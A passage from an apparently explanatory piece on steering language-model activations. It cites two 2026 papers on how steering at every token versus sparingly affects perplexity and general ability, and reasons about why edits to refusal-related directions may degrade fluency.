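An edit can also act on too many tokens within a reply. In *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), steering Llama 3.1 8B at every token made its replies more repetitive and raised their perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is, from 23.0 to 48.6. At a fifth of that rate, perplexity was 27.2. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) likewise reports that, for many behaviours, steering briefly at the start of a reply preserves general abilities better than steering continuously and keeps much of the intended effect.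 Both papers study steering in general, so the benefit may be larger or smaller for projections that affect refusal.

Still, they show why a drop in reasoning or fluency after an edit at every position could have more than one cause. If the damage disappears when an edit to the same direction skips harmless prompts and tokens that don't need it, the original edit was applied too broadly. If the damage remains on the tokens that do need the edit, even with a direction computed from well-matched prompts, shared features are the more likely cause.
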